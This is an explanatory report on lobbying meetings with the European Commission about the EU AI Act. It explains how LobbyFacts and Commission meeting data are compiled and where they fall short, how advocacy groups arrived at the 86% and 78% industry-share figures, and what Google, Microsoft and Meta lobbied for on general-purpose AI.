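# Who met the European Commission about the AI Act: the LobbyFacts data, 2021–2024

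## Where the data on lobby meetings comes from

The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, publishes a list of the meetings its most senior officials hold with lobbyists. Campaign groups have used this list to find out who met those officials about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) put industry's share of that year's meetings on AI at 86%. In March 2024, the Observatory (2024) gave 78% for the same year in a joint statement with the German group LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales. "Industry" here means companies and trade associations of every kind, not only the big American technology firms. Interpreting either figure requires knowing which meetings the Commission lists and what was happening in Brussels in 2023.

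### The AI Act, 2021–2024

Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the Commission's proposal in April 2021, according to PYMNTS. Depending on the risk, it would ban some uses of AI, put stricter rules on others and leave most alone.

The Commission cannot pass a law by itself. It sends its proposal to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each works out its own version, and for the AI Act the Council had its version in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators from the two then settle on a common text in closed talks called trilogues, which the Commission also attends, officially as a neutral mediator. Because the Commission wrote the original text and takes part in these talks, lobbyists have good reason to meet its officials long after the proposal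 is out.

The trilogue on the AI Act produced a deal in December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to the Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024. So both percentages cover the year in which the Parliament settled its position and the three institutions negotiated the deal.

Much of that bargaining concerned AI that the 2021 proposal fitted badly. The proposal regulated uses, but a system like ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, has no single use. The Council used the term "general-purpose AI" for AI with many possible uses; the Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) gives ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E as examples. In 2023 the Parliament preferred "foundation model", a term from a Stanford University paper for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.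 The final Act uses "general-purpose AI", but someone searching meeting records for the subject has to try both terms, along with plain "AI".

### One meeting, from registration to database

On 24 May 2023, Google met Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market. The meeting is a useful example because two people later asked the Commission for documents about it.

Before it could meet the Commission, Google needed an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence its institutions. The Parliament and the Commission set up the Register in 2011, and the Council joined in 2021. The European Court of Auditors counted more than 12,000 entries at the end of 2022. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, organisations register themselves using an online form that takes 20 to 30 minutes. A secretariat checks the form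 and issues a number, but the registrant stays responsible for the accuracy of the data.

Registration is voluntary because the Register is based on an agreement between the three institutions rather than a law. But commissioners and their cabinets, which are their private offices of advisers, may meet only registered lobbyists, so in practice a company that wants to see a commissioner has to register. The auditors found that from 2019 to 2022, the period they examined, the same rule applied to directors-general, the civil servants who head the Commission's departments, but not to officials below them.

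*Google meeting 2023-05-24*, a request by the journalist van Vucht for the meeting's papers, lists Breton and two members of his cabinet, Maurits-Jan Prinz and Eleonora Ocello, on the Commission's side. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was due to see Breton that day, according to Reuters' *Alphabet CEO to meet EU industry chief Breton, EU deputy chief*. According to the Observatory, the two men announced an AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments for companies to follow until the Act took effect.

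Breton's office now had two weeks to publish the meeting. The rule in force was the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014), which covered commissioners and their cabinets. A second *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (2014), in nearly the same words, covered directors-general. A published entry had to contain:

- the date and place of the meeting
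- the name of the commissioner, cabinet member or director-general
- the name of the organisation
- the subject

The disclosure rule did not require a meeting entry to include the lobbyist's name, and the Commission could not publish that name without the person's consent. An entry for "Google" may therefore refer to a meeting with the chief executive or with a junior policy officer. The rule also did not require minutes.

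According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice*, the Commission handles data on these meetings in an internal system called ATMOS and publishes it on the web pages of the commissioner or department concerned. It then shows a copy in the lobbyist's entry in the Transparency Register and offers the full list as a download on the EU's open data portal. The copy in the Register is presumably why many people, including specialists, mistakenly believe that officials record the meetings there. For example, Agence Europe's *European Commission tries to play down flaws in European Transparency Register* described the Register as one that "records meetings between Commissioners and lobbyists".

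Google is responsible for any error in the lobbying budget listed in its Register entry, while the Commission is responsible if a meeting with Breton is missing.

The last step is LobbyFacts, a public database that the Observatory and LobbyControl run together. According to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*, the site copies the Register once a day and the Commission's meetings list once a week, then matches each meeting to the registered organisation. Google's page, for example, shows its declared spending, lobbyists and meetings together. LobbyFacts also keeps Register entries going back to February 2012, which the official site no longer shows.

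Details of what was said at the 24 May 2023 meeting with Google have to come from other sources. Three weeks after the meeting, Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google*, requested the papers under the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission extended its deadline to 28 July and missed it. It eventually released documents including the briefing for the meeting, an official's report written afterwards and a letter dated 5 June. Van Vucht, of the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked again in November 2024 and received papers with the same titles.

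### What the list leaves out

The biggest limit of the data is that it covers only the most senior officials. In 2021–2024 the publication rules applied to only about 400 officials, while LobbyFacts puts the Commission's total staff at more than 30,000. Directors and heads of unit, who run the teams that do much of the detailed work on a law, could meet any lobbyist without publishing anything. The senior officials alone still account for many entries. Transparency International EU's *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* counted 14,397 meetings from the start of the Commission's term in 2019 until two years before its end.

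Even for those 400 officials, the rules did not cover every contact. The 2014 decisions define a meeting as a bilateral encounter that one side arranged to discuss EU policy. They exclude chance encounters, social occasions and anything within a formal administrative procedure, such as the competition and state-aid cases that the Register's guidelines give as examples. They also exclude meetings with governments, so the list would not show French ministers or American diplomats pressing a commissioner on foundation models. The Commission could also withhold an entry to protect, among other things, sensitive commercial information.

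LobbyFacts says that officials sometimes miss the two-week limit for publishing meetings, and that investigations have found meetings they failed to publish. The number of missing meetings is unknown and can't be estimated from the list.

Other meetings appear twice. This can happen when a commissioner and a cabinet member attend the same meeting and both report it. In July 2024 the LobbyFacts team described another likely cause. The Commission edits an entry after publishing it, and the database records the edited version as a new meeting. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024), a page on the employers' federation of that name, seems to contain an example. It lists a meeting with Commission Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič on 7 March 2023 twice, with an identical subject line. The entries differ only in the portfolio and how his title is listed. Counting from the Commission's own download should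 avoid duplicates caused by edits, but not those caused by two people reporting the same meeting.

Several correct entries can also come from one trip. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Pichai met three commissioners in a single day. Each commissioner publishes their own meetings, so a day like that should produce three entries.

The subject lines are the weakest part of the data for anyone studying a single law. Officials write them in their own words and keep them short. On the BusinessEurope page, one reads "Skills", another "Sanctions", and a third, from Breton's cabinet in July 2024, "will follow". A line from November 2023 lists the economy, the business environment, trade agreements and "digitalisation", which may or may not have included the AI Act. Some entries also contain errors. One gives "EU COMPETITIVENESS" as its location. Another, filed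 under BusinessEurope, is an interview with an editor of the news service Science|Business, apparently because a person or program confused the names.

Among these faults, duplicates add meetings to the count, while vague subject lines hide them. Percentages are skewed if the errors affect industry's meetings more than those of civil society (consumer, digital-rights and other non-commercial groups), or the reverse, and there is no way to tell from the list whether this happened.

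### The gap of 2021–2022

LobbyFacts shows no Register data from 20 September 2021 to 13 May 2022. Anyone studying the AI Act will encounter this gap, which begins five months after the Commission proposed the law. LobbyFacts omits the period because the daily files it copies lacked financial data for some registrants. The Register had changed its format in September 2021 and given organisations six months to update their entries, and the files remained incomplete for some weeks after that.

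LobbyFacts describes this as a gap in Register data only. The meeting data comes from a separate Commission dataset, which goes back to December 2014, and LobbyFacts mentions no such break there in its disclaimer. LobbyFacts therefore lacks what companies said they spent on lobbying in the winter of 2021–2022, but research on whom they met should not be affected, except perhaps when checking how a company described itself in the Register at the time. The 86% and 78% figures concern 2023, which is outside the gap.

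### Who runs LobbyFacts

Both operators openly take a position on lobbying. The Observatory's training slides for journalists, *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), describe the group as working "to expose and challenge" the privileged access of corporations. On its site, LobbyFacts calls for a legally binding register with effective sanctions, for the Commission to publish all its meetings with lobbyists, including those of lower-level officials, and for every registrant to declare how much it spends on lobbying each year.

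The two campaign groups' politics are a reason to examine how they choose and sort meetings, but much less of a reason to doubt the entries themselves. Commission officials write the entries, and anyone can check them against the Commission's own pages, as LobbyFacts tells its users to do. The European Court of Auditors largely agrees with the groups about the Register's weaknesses. It found duplicate registrations, incomplete financial data and missing mandatory fields, and noted that the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the Register.

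### Why totals from 2025 onwards do not compare

Campaigners got part of what they wanted in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* (2024) extended the duty to publish meetings to all management staff, down to heads of unit, from 1 January 2025. These managers, too, may now meet only registered lobbyists. A parallel act for commissioners and cabinets, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* (2024), requires minutes with the main points raised and the positions expressed, and managers have the same duty. Euronews (2025) put the number of officials covered at around 1,500, up from 400.

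In *New data, more corporate access?*, Kergueno (2025) counted 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission's term in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous term. Most of that rise may not reflect more lobbying, because about 1,100 additional officials had started to report their meetings. Kergueno also notes that the Commission stopped assigning topics to meetings in 2024, so the free-text subject line is now the main way to find those about AI.

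A researcher who wants a longer series can narrow the new data to the old group of officials, since entries for managers now include their function. The match will still be imperfect because the 2024 decisions dropped the word "bilateral" from the definition of a meeting and added an exemption for submissions that the Commission itself requested.

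## Counting the Commission's meetings on AI

In *Byte by byte*, published on 17 November 2023, the Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 (86.6%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 (12.4%) were with civil society and one (1.0%) was with academics or research institutes. The published figure of 86% for industry is rounded down from 86.6%.

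Anyone can attempt a count like this, since the Commission's list of meetings can be downloaded. The main task is deciding which rows to include. The Observatory published its rules for counting meetings in the Parliament but not in the Commission, and it named neither LobbyFacts nor the Commission's list as its source. Any explanation of how it reached 97 is therefore partly guesswork, but every such count requires the same steps.

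### Choosing the period and the officials

The Observatory presented its count as covering 2023, but published it with six weeks of the year left and gave no cut-off date for the Commission's meetings. Its Parliament data stops at 12 October, and the Commission data may stop at about the same time. Even data downloaded on the day of publication would have missed some meetings from early November, because officials have two weeks to disclose them.

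The choice of period affects the count because lobbyists time their meetings to the legislative calendar. According to the Observatory, Commission meetings on AI peaked in June and July 2023, just after the Parliament settled its position. A count covering only the first five months of 2023 would exclude that peak.

The publication rules give researchers less choice over which officials to include. A researcher could count only meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, but that would exclude directors-general like Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, the department that oversaw the drafting of the AI Act. Mistral AI, a French start-up that builds foundation models, met Viola to discuss generative AI just over two months after it was founded, according to the Observatory's March 2024 article on Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha.

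No version of the count includes contacts with lower-ranking officials. The Observatory tried to find some of these through a document request. In *Meetings on the AI Act*, filed in May 2023, its researcher Bram Vranken (2023) asked for all correspondence about the law since January between lobbyists and three units of DG Connect.

### Finding the meetings about AI

The next step is to search the subject lines for "artificial intelligence", "AI", and terms such as "foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "ChatGPT". The subject lines are not always in English, so the search also needs the French "IA" and the German "KI".

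The abbreviations produce false matches when a search ignores capitals and word boundaries. Such a search finds "ai" in "Ukraine", "state aid" and "supply chain", "ia" in "media" and "ki" in "skills". Matching whole words removes most of these, and the total of around a hundred is small enough to read every hit.

Deciding which meetings were about AI is harder. A search for "AI Act" alone misses entries that just read "AI", many of which probably concerned the law. A search for any mention of AI adds meetings on research funding or hospitals, and meetings where AI was one of six agenda items. Both searches miss meetings filed under "digital policy". The choice of search will change the total, but it will change the industry share only if meetings with companies tend to have different kinds of subject line from meetings with civil society groups. That is possible, but nobody seems to have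 checked.

*Byte by byte* refers to meetings "on AI", but the Observatory's press release for the report calls the Parliament's meetings "on the AI Act". "Meetings on AI" is the safer wording, because the count included any meeting that mentioned AI in its title or a related field.

### Removing duplicates and sorting the organisations

Duplicates would have little effect on industry's share of the meetings unless there were many of them. If ten of the 84 industry meetings were repeats and none of the non-industry meetings were, removing the repeats would leave 74 industry meetings out of 87, or 85.1%, a drop of 1.5 percentage points. The share would fall below 78% only if at least 38 industry meetings were repeats, again with no non-industry repeats.

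How organisations are sorted has a much stronger effect. With a total of 97 meetings, moving one from industry to another category lowers the industry share by about one percentage point, and some organisations, most obviously think tanks, could reasonably go in more than one category. LobbyControl's *Methodik zu den Zahlen und Daten im EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (2024), the method sheet for its report on EU lobbying, sorts the whole Transparency Register into business, civil society and other. It places think tanks and research institutes under business, together with consultancies and law firms. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the Observatory's February 2023 report on the AI Act, groups think tanks with universities instead.

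The data in that report shows how much the business share can depend on how organisations are sorted. It covers 1,012 meetings in the Parliament, of which 565 (56%) were with companies and trade associations and 127 were with academics, think tanks and research institutes. Counting all 127 as business would raise the business share to 68%. Some of those 127 meetings were with universities, so the share under LobbyControl's sorting would lie somewhere between 56% and 68%.

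A think tank may do independent research and still depend on corporate money. The Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, for example, led a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, and the Observatory reports that all the Big Tech companies fund the centre.

A researcher can avoid some of these decisions by using the Register's categories, but organisations choose their own, and LobbyControl warns that this distorts the figures. It also believes some organisations registered as non-governmental really work for business. Looking up each organisation is slower but probably better, provided the researcher publishes the resulting list.

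Industry's share depends on which meetings are included in the total. Industry had 84 of all 97 meetings, or 86.6%. If only meetings with industry and civil society count, its share is 84 of 96, or 87.5%. Industry had seven meetings for each one that civil society had.

### How much of industry is Big Tech

The 84 meetings were with industry as a whole. The Observatory gave a figure for the Commission's meetings with only one company, Google, which met commissioners and their cabinets ten times on AI in 2023, two fewer than all of civil society together. The rest of the top five were also Big Tech companies, but *Byte by byte* gives no figures for Microsoft, Meta or any of the others.

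Google led the list with ten meetings, so each of the other four Big Tech companies had at most ten. Together the five had at most 50 of the 97 meetings, or 52%, and probably fewer. This limit may be slightly too low, because Google's ten may leave out meetings with directors-general. Even so, an article that puts Big Tech's share at 86% is wrong by a wide margin.

The Observatory published more detail for the Parliament, including a top ten for the period up to January 2023. Google had 28 meetings, Microsoft 14 and Meta 10. Two German engineering companies, Siemens and Bosch, had 12 and nine, about as many as Meta. Amazon and Apple were not on the list, so they had at most nine each. The five American companies therefore had at most 70 of industry's 565 meetings, or about an eighth. Big Tech's share may well have been larger at the Commission, given which companies were in the top five there.

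These limits cover only meetings under the companies' own names. Big Tech companies also sit on the board of DOT Europe, a trade association for internet companies, and Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all sponsor Allied for Startups, a network that speaks for start-ups. It is debatable whether a meeting with Allied for Startups counts as a Big Tech meeting. The network says it forms its positions in consultation with its member associations, but observers quoted by the Observatory find those positions closely aligned with its sponsors' positions.

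The label "Big Tech" is also loose. LobbyControl included the telecom operators Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom when it added up the lobbying budgets of the ten biggest "Big Tech" companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory has blurred the distinction in its own publicity. Its December 2023 statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, mentions visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, then immediately claims that this "resulted in" industry's 86% share of the meetings. Those visits can account for only a few of the 84 meetings.

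### From 86% to 78%

Four months after *Byte by byte*, the figure for 2023 had fallen to 78%. The Observatory's article on Mistral and Aleph Alpha correctly describes this as the share of senior officials' meetings on AI that were with corporate interests. In a joint press release of 12 March 2024, the Observatory and its partners misstated it as "78% of senior Commission officials meeting with industry on AI". That would mean more than 300 of the roughly 400 officials had met industry about AI.

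Neither text includes the numbers behind the percentage. LobbyControl published them a month later in *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024). The report gives 120 Commission meetings on AI regulation in 2023, 93 of them with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society. The industry share is therefore 77.5%, which rounds to 78%. The report credits the data, accessed on 18 March 2024, to the Observatory, which had collected it with LobbyFacts. LobbyFacts was probably the source in November as well.

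| | November 2023 count | Full-year count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 84 | 93 | +9 |
| Civil society | 12 | 21 | +9 |
| Other | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Total | 97 | 120 | +23 |
| Industry share | 86.6% | 77.5% | −9.1 points |

A longer period can easily explain why the total rose by 23, but it less easily explains the change in who the meetings were with. If the additional meetings had been like the first 97, about 20 of them would have been with industry. Instead, industry's total rose by nine, or 39% of the additional meetings, and civil society's total nearly doubled in what must have been the last few months of the year.

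The Commission may have met many more civil society groups as the trilogue neared its end. The Observatory cites a journalist's account that Big Tech was lobbying less by then because Mistral was making its case. That would fit a lower industry share, though Mistral is also industry. Alternatively, the Observatory may have changed its search terms or reclassified some organisations. If the 23 later meetings had the same mix as the earlier ones, moving 11 meetings out of industry would give the new industry total of 93. Several of these factors may have combined, and entries that officials published late or edited could also have contributed.

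The groups do not seem to have explained the change. Their March texts give 78% without mentioning 86%, and LobbyControl's method sheet names only the source of the data, LobbyFacts, and the group that prepared it, the Observatory. Comparing the two lists of meetings row by row would show why the figures differ.

For 2023 as a whole, 78% is the better figure because it covers the full year and its totals and source are public. The 86% figure covers an unspecified part of the year and should be cited with that caveat. The difference between them is larger than it looks, since 86% corresponds to 7 industry meetings for every civil society meeting, and 78% to about 4.4.

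### The same count for the Parliament

The Observatory's figures for the Parliament come from Parltrack, a project that collects data from the Parliament's website, rather than from LobbyFacts, which covers meetings with the Commission. The coding rules are public, which makes these counts easier to check.

By 16 January 2023, Parltrack had found 35,287 lobby meetings of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The Observatory classed 1,012 of them, with 551 lobbyists, as about AI. A meeting qualified if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language or AIDA, a Parliament committee on AI. The Observatory then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type, and left the type blank where it found nothing. Industry and trade associations had 56% of the meetings and civil society had 13%.

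*Byte by byte* uses data that Parltrack collected again on 12 October. The Observatory found 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 185 (67%) were with industry and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. MEPs held 225 of the 277 before the Parliament's vote in June. The Commission's busiest months came after that vote, so lobbyists seem to have moved from the Parliament to the Commission as the law did.

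The Observatory says industry's share rose from 56% to about two-thirds. That may be right, but its published rules for the 2023 count no longer mention AIDA, so the two searches may differ slightly.

Part of the gap between the Parliament's 56% and the Commission's 78% exists because the two sources cover different meetings, so the gap alone doesn't show that MEPs were far more open to other voices. The Parliament data includes 154 meetings with governments and public agencies, whereas the Commission's list leaves governments out. Without those 154 meetings, industry's share of the earlier Parliament count rises from 56% to 66%.

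The Parliament's records are also incomplete. In early 2023, only MEPs in charge of a law for the Parliament or for their political group had to report meetings. Reporting was optional for other MEPs, and assistants, who do much of the drafting, reported nothing. Some MEPs who were obliged to report did so only after the Observatory contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI. The Parliament's total therefore depends heavily on which MEPs were willing to report. The Observatory found that the Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of all civil society meetings but only 13% of those with industry. If these groups report more diligently than others, the data will understate industry's share.

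### Other years

There seems to be no published count of the Commission's meetings on AI for 2021, 2022 or 2024. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* covers the first two years of the AI Act but counts only the Parliament's meetings. It is therefore unknown whether industry's share of the Commission's meetings rose after ChatGPT appeared, although the Commission's list of meetings goes back far enough to check.

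Counts from neighbouring years do not show how many meetings concerned the AI Act. In 2021 the Observatory and LobbyControl counted more than 270 Commission meetings, 75% of them with industry, but according to Decision Marketing's *Tech giants lobby Brussels ‘through the back door’*, these concerned the EU's proposed laws on digital services and digital markets. Kergueno found 492 Commission meetings that mentioned digital policy in the months after December 2024. These include meetings on the AI Act, but those are not counted separately.

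The Observatory and LobbyControl counted 146 meetings between tech companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, and 232 with MEPs, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most common topic, but the totals cover every topic. They also leave out meetings with everyone other than tech companies, so they can't be used to calculate industry's share of all meetings.

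### What the tech sector spends

The Observatory and LobbyControl often publish the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying alongside their meeting counts. The spending figure comes from what organisations declare in the Transparency Register.

In 2021, 612 technology companies and associations spent €97 million on lobbying EU institutions, and ten companies accounted for €32 million of it, according to Agence Europe's *Technology industry spends big money to influence EU institutions*. By 2023 the total had risen 16.5% to €113 million, spread across 651 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). The top ten were by then spending almost €40 million (Agence Europe, 2023), so they account for about half of the increase. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) puts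 the 2025 total at €151 million, with Meta spending €10 million and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each.

None of this spending can be attributed specifically to the AI Act. Organisations declare one budget in the Register for all their EU lobbying, and in these years the same companies were also lobbying on the laws on digital services and markets. The declarations also cover a financial year that has already ended, so the €113 million published in September 2023 probably reflects mostly 2022, before the most intense lobbying over foundation models.

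A newer total is lower because it covers fewer organisations, not because spending collapsed. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports €73 million for large technology companies in 2026, less than half the 2025 figure. The study behind it included only companies and associations that spend more than €1 million a year, as Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP, explains. About 173 across all sectors met that threshold, whereas the 2023 total covered 651 organisations in the digital industry alone. On this narrower basis, tech spending had risen by nearly 60% since 2020.

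## How the findings were used in the dispute over general-purpose AI

The Commission's list does not show what the lobbyists wanted, so the Observatory, LobbyControl and several journalists have filed document requests to find out. The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend the deadline by another 15.

### One request, from entry to reply

On 25 October 2023, during the trilogue, Google met Wojtek Talko and Daniel Braun, who worked in the cabinet of Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. In *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google*, a request dated 10 October 2024, Schenk (2024) asked on LobbyControl's behalf for every document about the meeting, including emails, handwritten notes, recordings and briefings. Schenk identified the meeting by its date, the two officials and the company, details that a public entry contains.

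The Commission's Secretariat-General registered the request the same day and set a deadline of 31 October, then extended it to 22 November, saying it had to examine large files. Its reply has two attachments and a reference dated 29 November, a week after the new deadline. *Lobby Control*, the group's page on the request website AsktheEU, lists the response under 30 January 2025, so the papers may have arrived even later. The request is marked "partially successful", a label chosen by the site's users. On either date, the papers came about a year after the AI Act deal, too late for anyone to use them in the negotiations.

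Also on 10 October, Schenk requested the papers on Google's meeting with Jourová herself (*2023-10-25 Meeting with Google and Jourová*), which took place on the same day as the other meeting. The Commission therefore seems to have listed Google twice for that day, and minutes could show whether the second entry is a duplicate.

LobbyControl's page lists 11 requests about Google meetings in 2023 and 2024. Five are marked successful, three are marked partially successful, and three have no verdict yet. Requests by a colleague, Duffy, had similar results. Duffy received six attachments in response to *Věra Jourová meeting with Google 2023-05-29* (Duffy, 2024) and marked the request successful. Duffy received two in response to *2023-06-27 Cabinet member of Věra Jourová meeting with Google* (Duffy, 2024) and marked it partially successful. The Commission extended the deadline for a third request,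 *2023-09-26 Meeting with Google* (Duffy, 2024), only after a reminder.

Even the file names in a reply can be useful. In *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, Van Vucht received three files about a meeting between Google and two of Breton's advisers. The title of one, an official's report, gives the subjects as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. That would be enough to decide whether to count the meeting, however vague its subject line. Another file lists the documents the Commission found and how much of each it disclosed.

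The Commission sometimes has no documents to disclose. It had none when Van Vucht asked about another meeting with Talko in *Google meeting 2022-11-24*. One requester complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after the Commission said it held no documents on ten meetings and no minutes of five more. In another Ombudsman case, the Commission refused to name the lobbyists at a high-level meeting.

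The Commission can also withhold documents it has. According to The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026), the newspaper needed a year and an appeal to get letters from Meta, Google and Amazon to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Roberto Viola first refused, arguing that release could harm the companies' commercial interests. The letters were fairly routine. A Commission spokesman told the newspaper that the Commission receives about 700 requests a year and releases documents in nearly 80% of cases, a figure that presumably includes partial releases.

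### What the companies asked for

The papers from 2022 and 2023 are largely about which company should have legal duties under the AI Act. For example, a software firm might build a tool for screening job applicants on top of a Google model. The Act treats employment as a high-risk area, so someone has to check the tool for bias. The dispute was over whether only the software firm should have duties, or Google as well.

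Google wanted the duties to fall on the software firm rather than on the developer of the general-purpose system. In a paper to the Commission dated 11 July 2022, which the Observatory obtained, it wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. While chairing the Council, France had just proposed some duties for developers. That autumn, Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that a developer can't comply with rules written for high-risk purposes without knowing what a tool will be used for.

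That argument is reasonable, but it leaves the work to companies that did not build the model and may be much smaller. The Observatory made this objection, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign an industry letter calling for the exemption.

In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in the Observatory's data for 2023. Microsoft was also talking to the Commission and, according to minutes the Observatory obtained, wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the Observatory that members of Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments and that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility". The Parliament then dropped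 the blanket high-risk label and gave foundation models their own duties.

By the autumn Google and Microsoft were lobbying over which models those duties should cover. They sent their papers from this period to national governments, and the Observatory got them by asking Sweden's, so the Commission's list would not have led to them. In early September Google wanted rules only for "the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". On 13 October Microsoft also asked for rules on only the most capable models, but did not limit them to high-risk uses. A few days later Google urged the negotiators to reject a proposed top tier of duties for advanced models. This fits its September position if, as seems likely, the tier would have applied whatever a model was used for.

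The Observatory takes Microsoft's paper as clear evidence of inside knowledge, because the press did not report the plan for tiers until 17 October. Microsoft may well have had a source, but Google had used nearly the same phrase a month earlier, so Microsoft could have thought of it without a leak.

Both companies opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' own working document. Three columns held the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the fourth, where the negotiators would put their agreed draft, held Meta's suggested wording. The Observatory points out that civil society groups rarely have the staff to produce anything similar.

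### The figures in the dispute, 2023–2024

The Observatory timed several of its publications to the negotiations and included a demand in each. The table also includes *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an article by an outside writer, Jascha Bareis, on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law.

| Date | Text | Addressed to | Demand | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | *The lobbying ghost in the machine* | The public, through a petition | Open the trilogues to scrutiny | 56% of MEPs' meetings on AI |
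| November 2023 | *Byte by byte* | EU institutions | Restrict Big Tech's access | 86% of the Commission's meetings |
| Late 2023 | Vranken's article in Social Europe | General readers | Restrict Big Tech lobbying, as with tobacco | 86% |
| 5 December 2023 | Verfassungsblog article | Readers interested in law | Cover foundation models in the Act | €97 million in yearly lobbying |
| December 2023, day of the trilogue | Observatory statement | Lawmakers | Put the public interest first | 86% |
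| 12 March 2024 | Joint press release of three groups | The EU, a day before the Parliament's vote | Balance in carrying out the Act | 78% |

In February 2023 the Observatory's main complaint was secrecy. The Council had put off most decisions on general-purpose AI, and the Observatory expected closed talks to favour lobbyists with money and contacts. Thousands of people signed the petition. For publicity, the Observatory used a raw number instead of the percentage. Its text, as carried in Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, refers to at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests "on the AI Act". That is an overstatement, because the count covers any meeting on AI and starts in 2019, before the Commission had proposed the Act.

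By November the dispute had narrowed to foundation models. France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on them and wanted codes of conduct instead, which Bareis describes as ethical principles with no outside checks or sanctions. Talks broke down on 10 November. A week later the Observatory published *Byte by byte*. In its press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, it said the governments were acting under pressure from Big Tech and their own industries.

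The 86% is weak support for that claim because it covers meetings at the Commission, while the resistance came from national governments, and because it does not measure Big Tech's share. The Observatory had other evidence about the governments, including an insider's account of the talks, an open letter from 150 European companies and an October meeting between the three countries' officials and the tech industry.

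In Social Europe, Vranken wrote that the European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had put pressure on their own governments. The December statement more bluntly calls the change of course "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" and mentions the European companies only as having joined in.

Bareis cited the Observatory's research at length but not the 86% figure, which had been published less than three weeks earlier. The article relies on older figures that are not specific to the AI Act, including what seems to be the 2021 count of meetings on the laws on digital services and markets. It attributes 192 of those 271 meetings to industry, which is 71% rather than 75%. Its case for regulation relies more on the technical point that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every application built on it.

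By March 2024 the text was settled. The day before MEPs voted on it, the three groups wanted balanced participation in the remaining work, such as technical standards and the advisory body for the new AI Office, and did not ask MEPs to reject the text. Besides the 78% figure, they reported 12 high-level meetings between Aleph Alpha and the German government from June to November 2023, which LobbyFacts would not have shown.

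MEPs and major newspapers seem to have made little use of the percentages, but some MEPs supported the two organisations' wider campaign. In February 2023, Agence Europe reported that members of four political groups, from the Left to the liberals, had backed lobbyleaks.eu, the organisations' website for collecting information on questionable lobbying by the five big American companies.

In June 2023, *TIME* magazine relied on documents to report that OpenAI had pushed for weaker rules in Europe while publicly calling for stronger ones (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft in September 2022 because EU policymakers had asked it to, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*). Neither the Commission nor any company seems to have publicly challenged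 the 86% or the 78%.

### The Code of Practice, 2025

The Act left many details on general-purpose AI to a voluntary Code of Practice, meant to help model developers comply. In April 2025, as experts appointed by the Commission were finishing the code, the Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*. They again used lobby papers and interviews, but looked at who could take part in the drafting instead of counting Commission meetings.

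The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. According to the Observatory, only the model developers could attend workshops with the people leading the drafting, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so attended larger meetings, for which they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer.

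Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Google was comparing numbers of participants and the two groups were comparing access.

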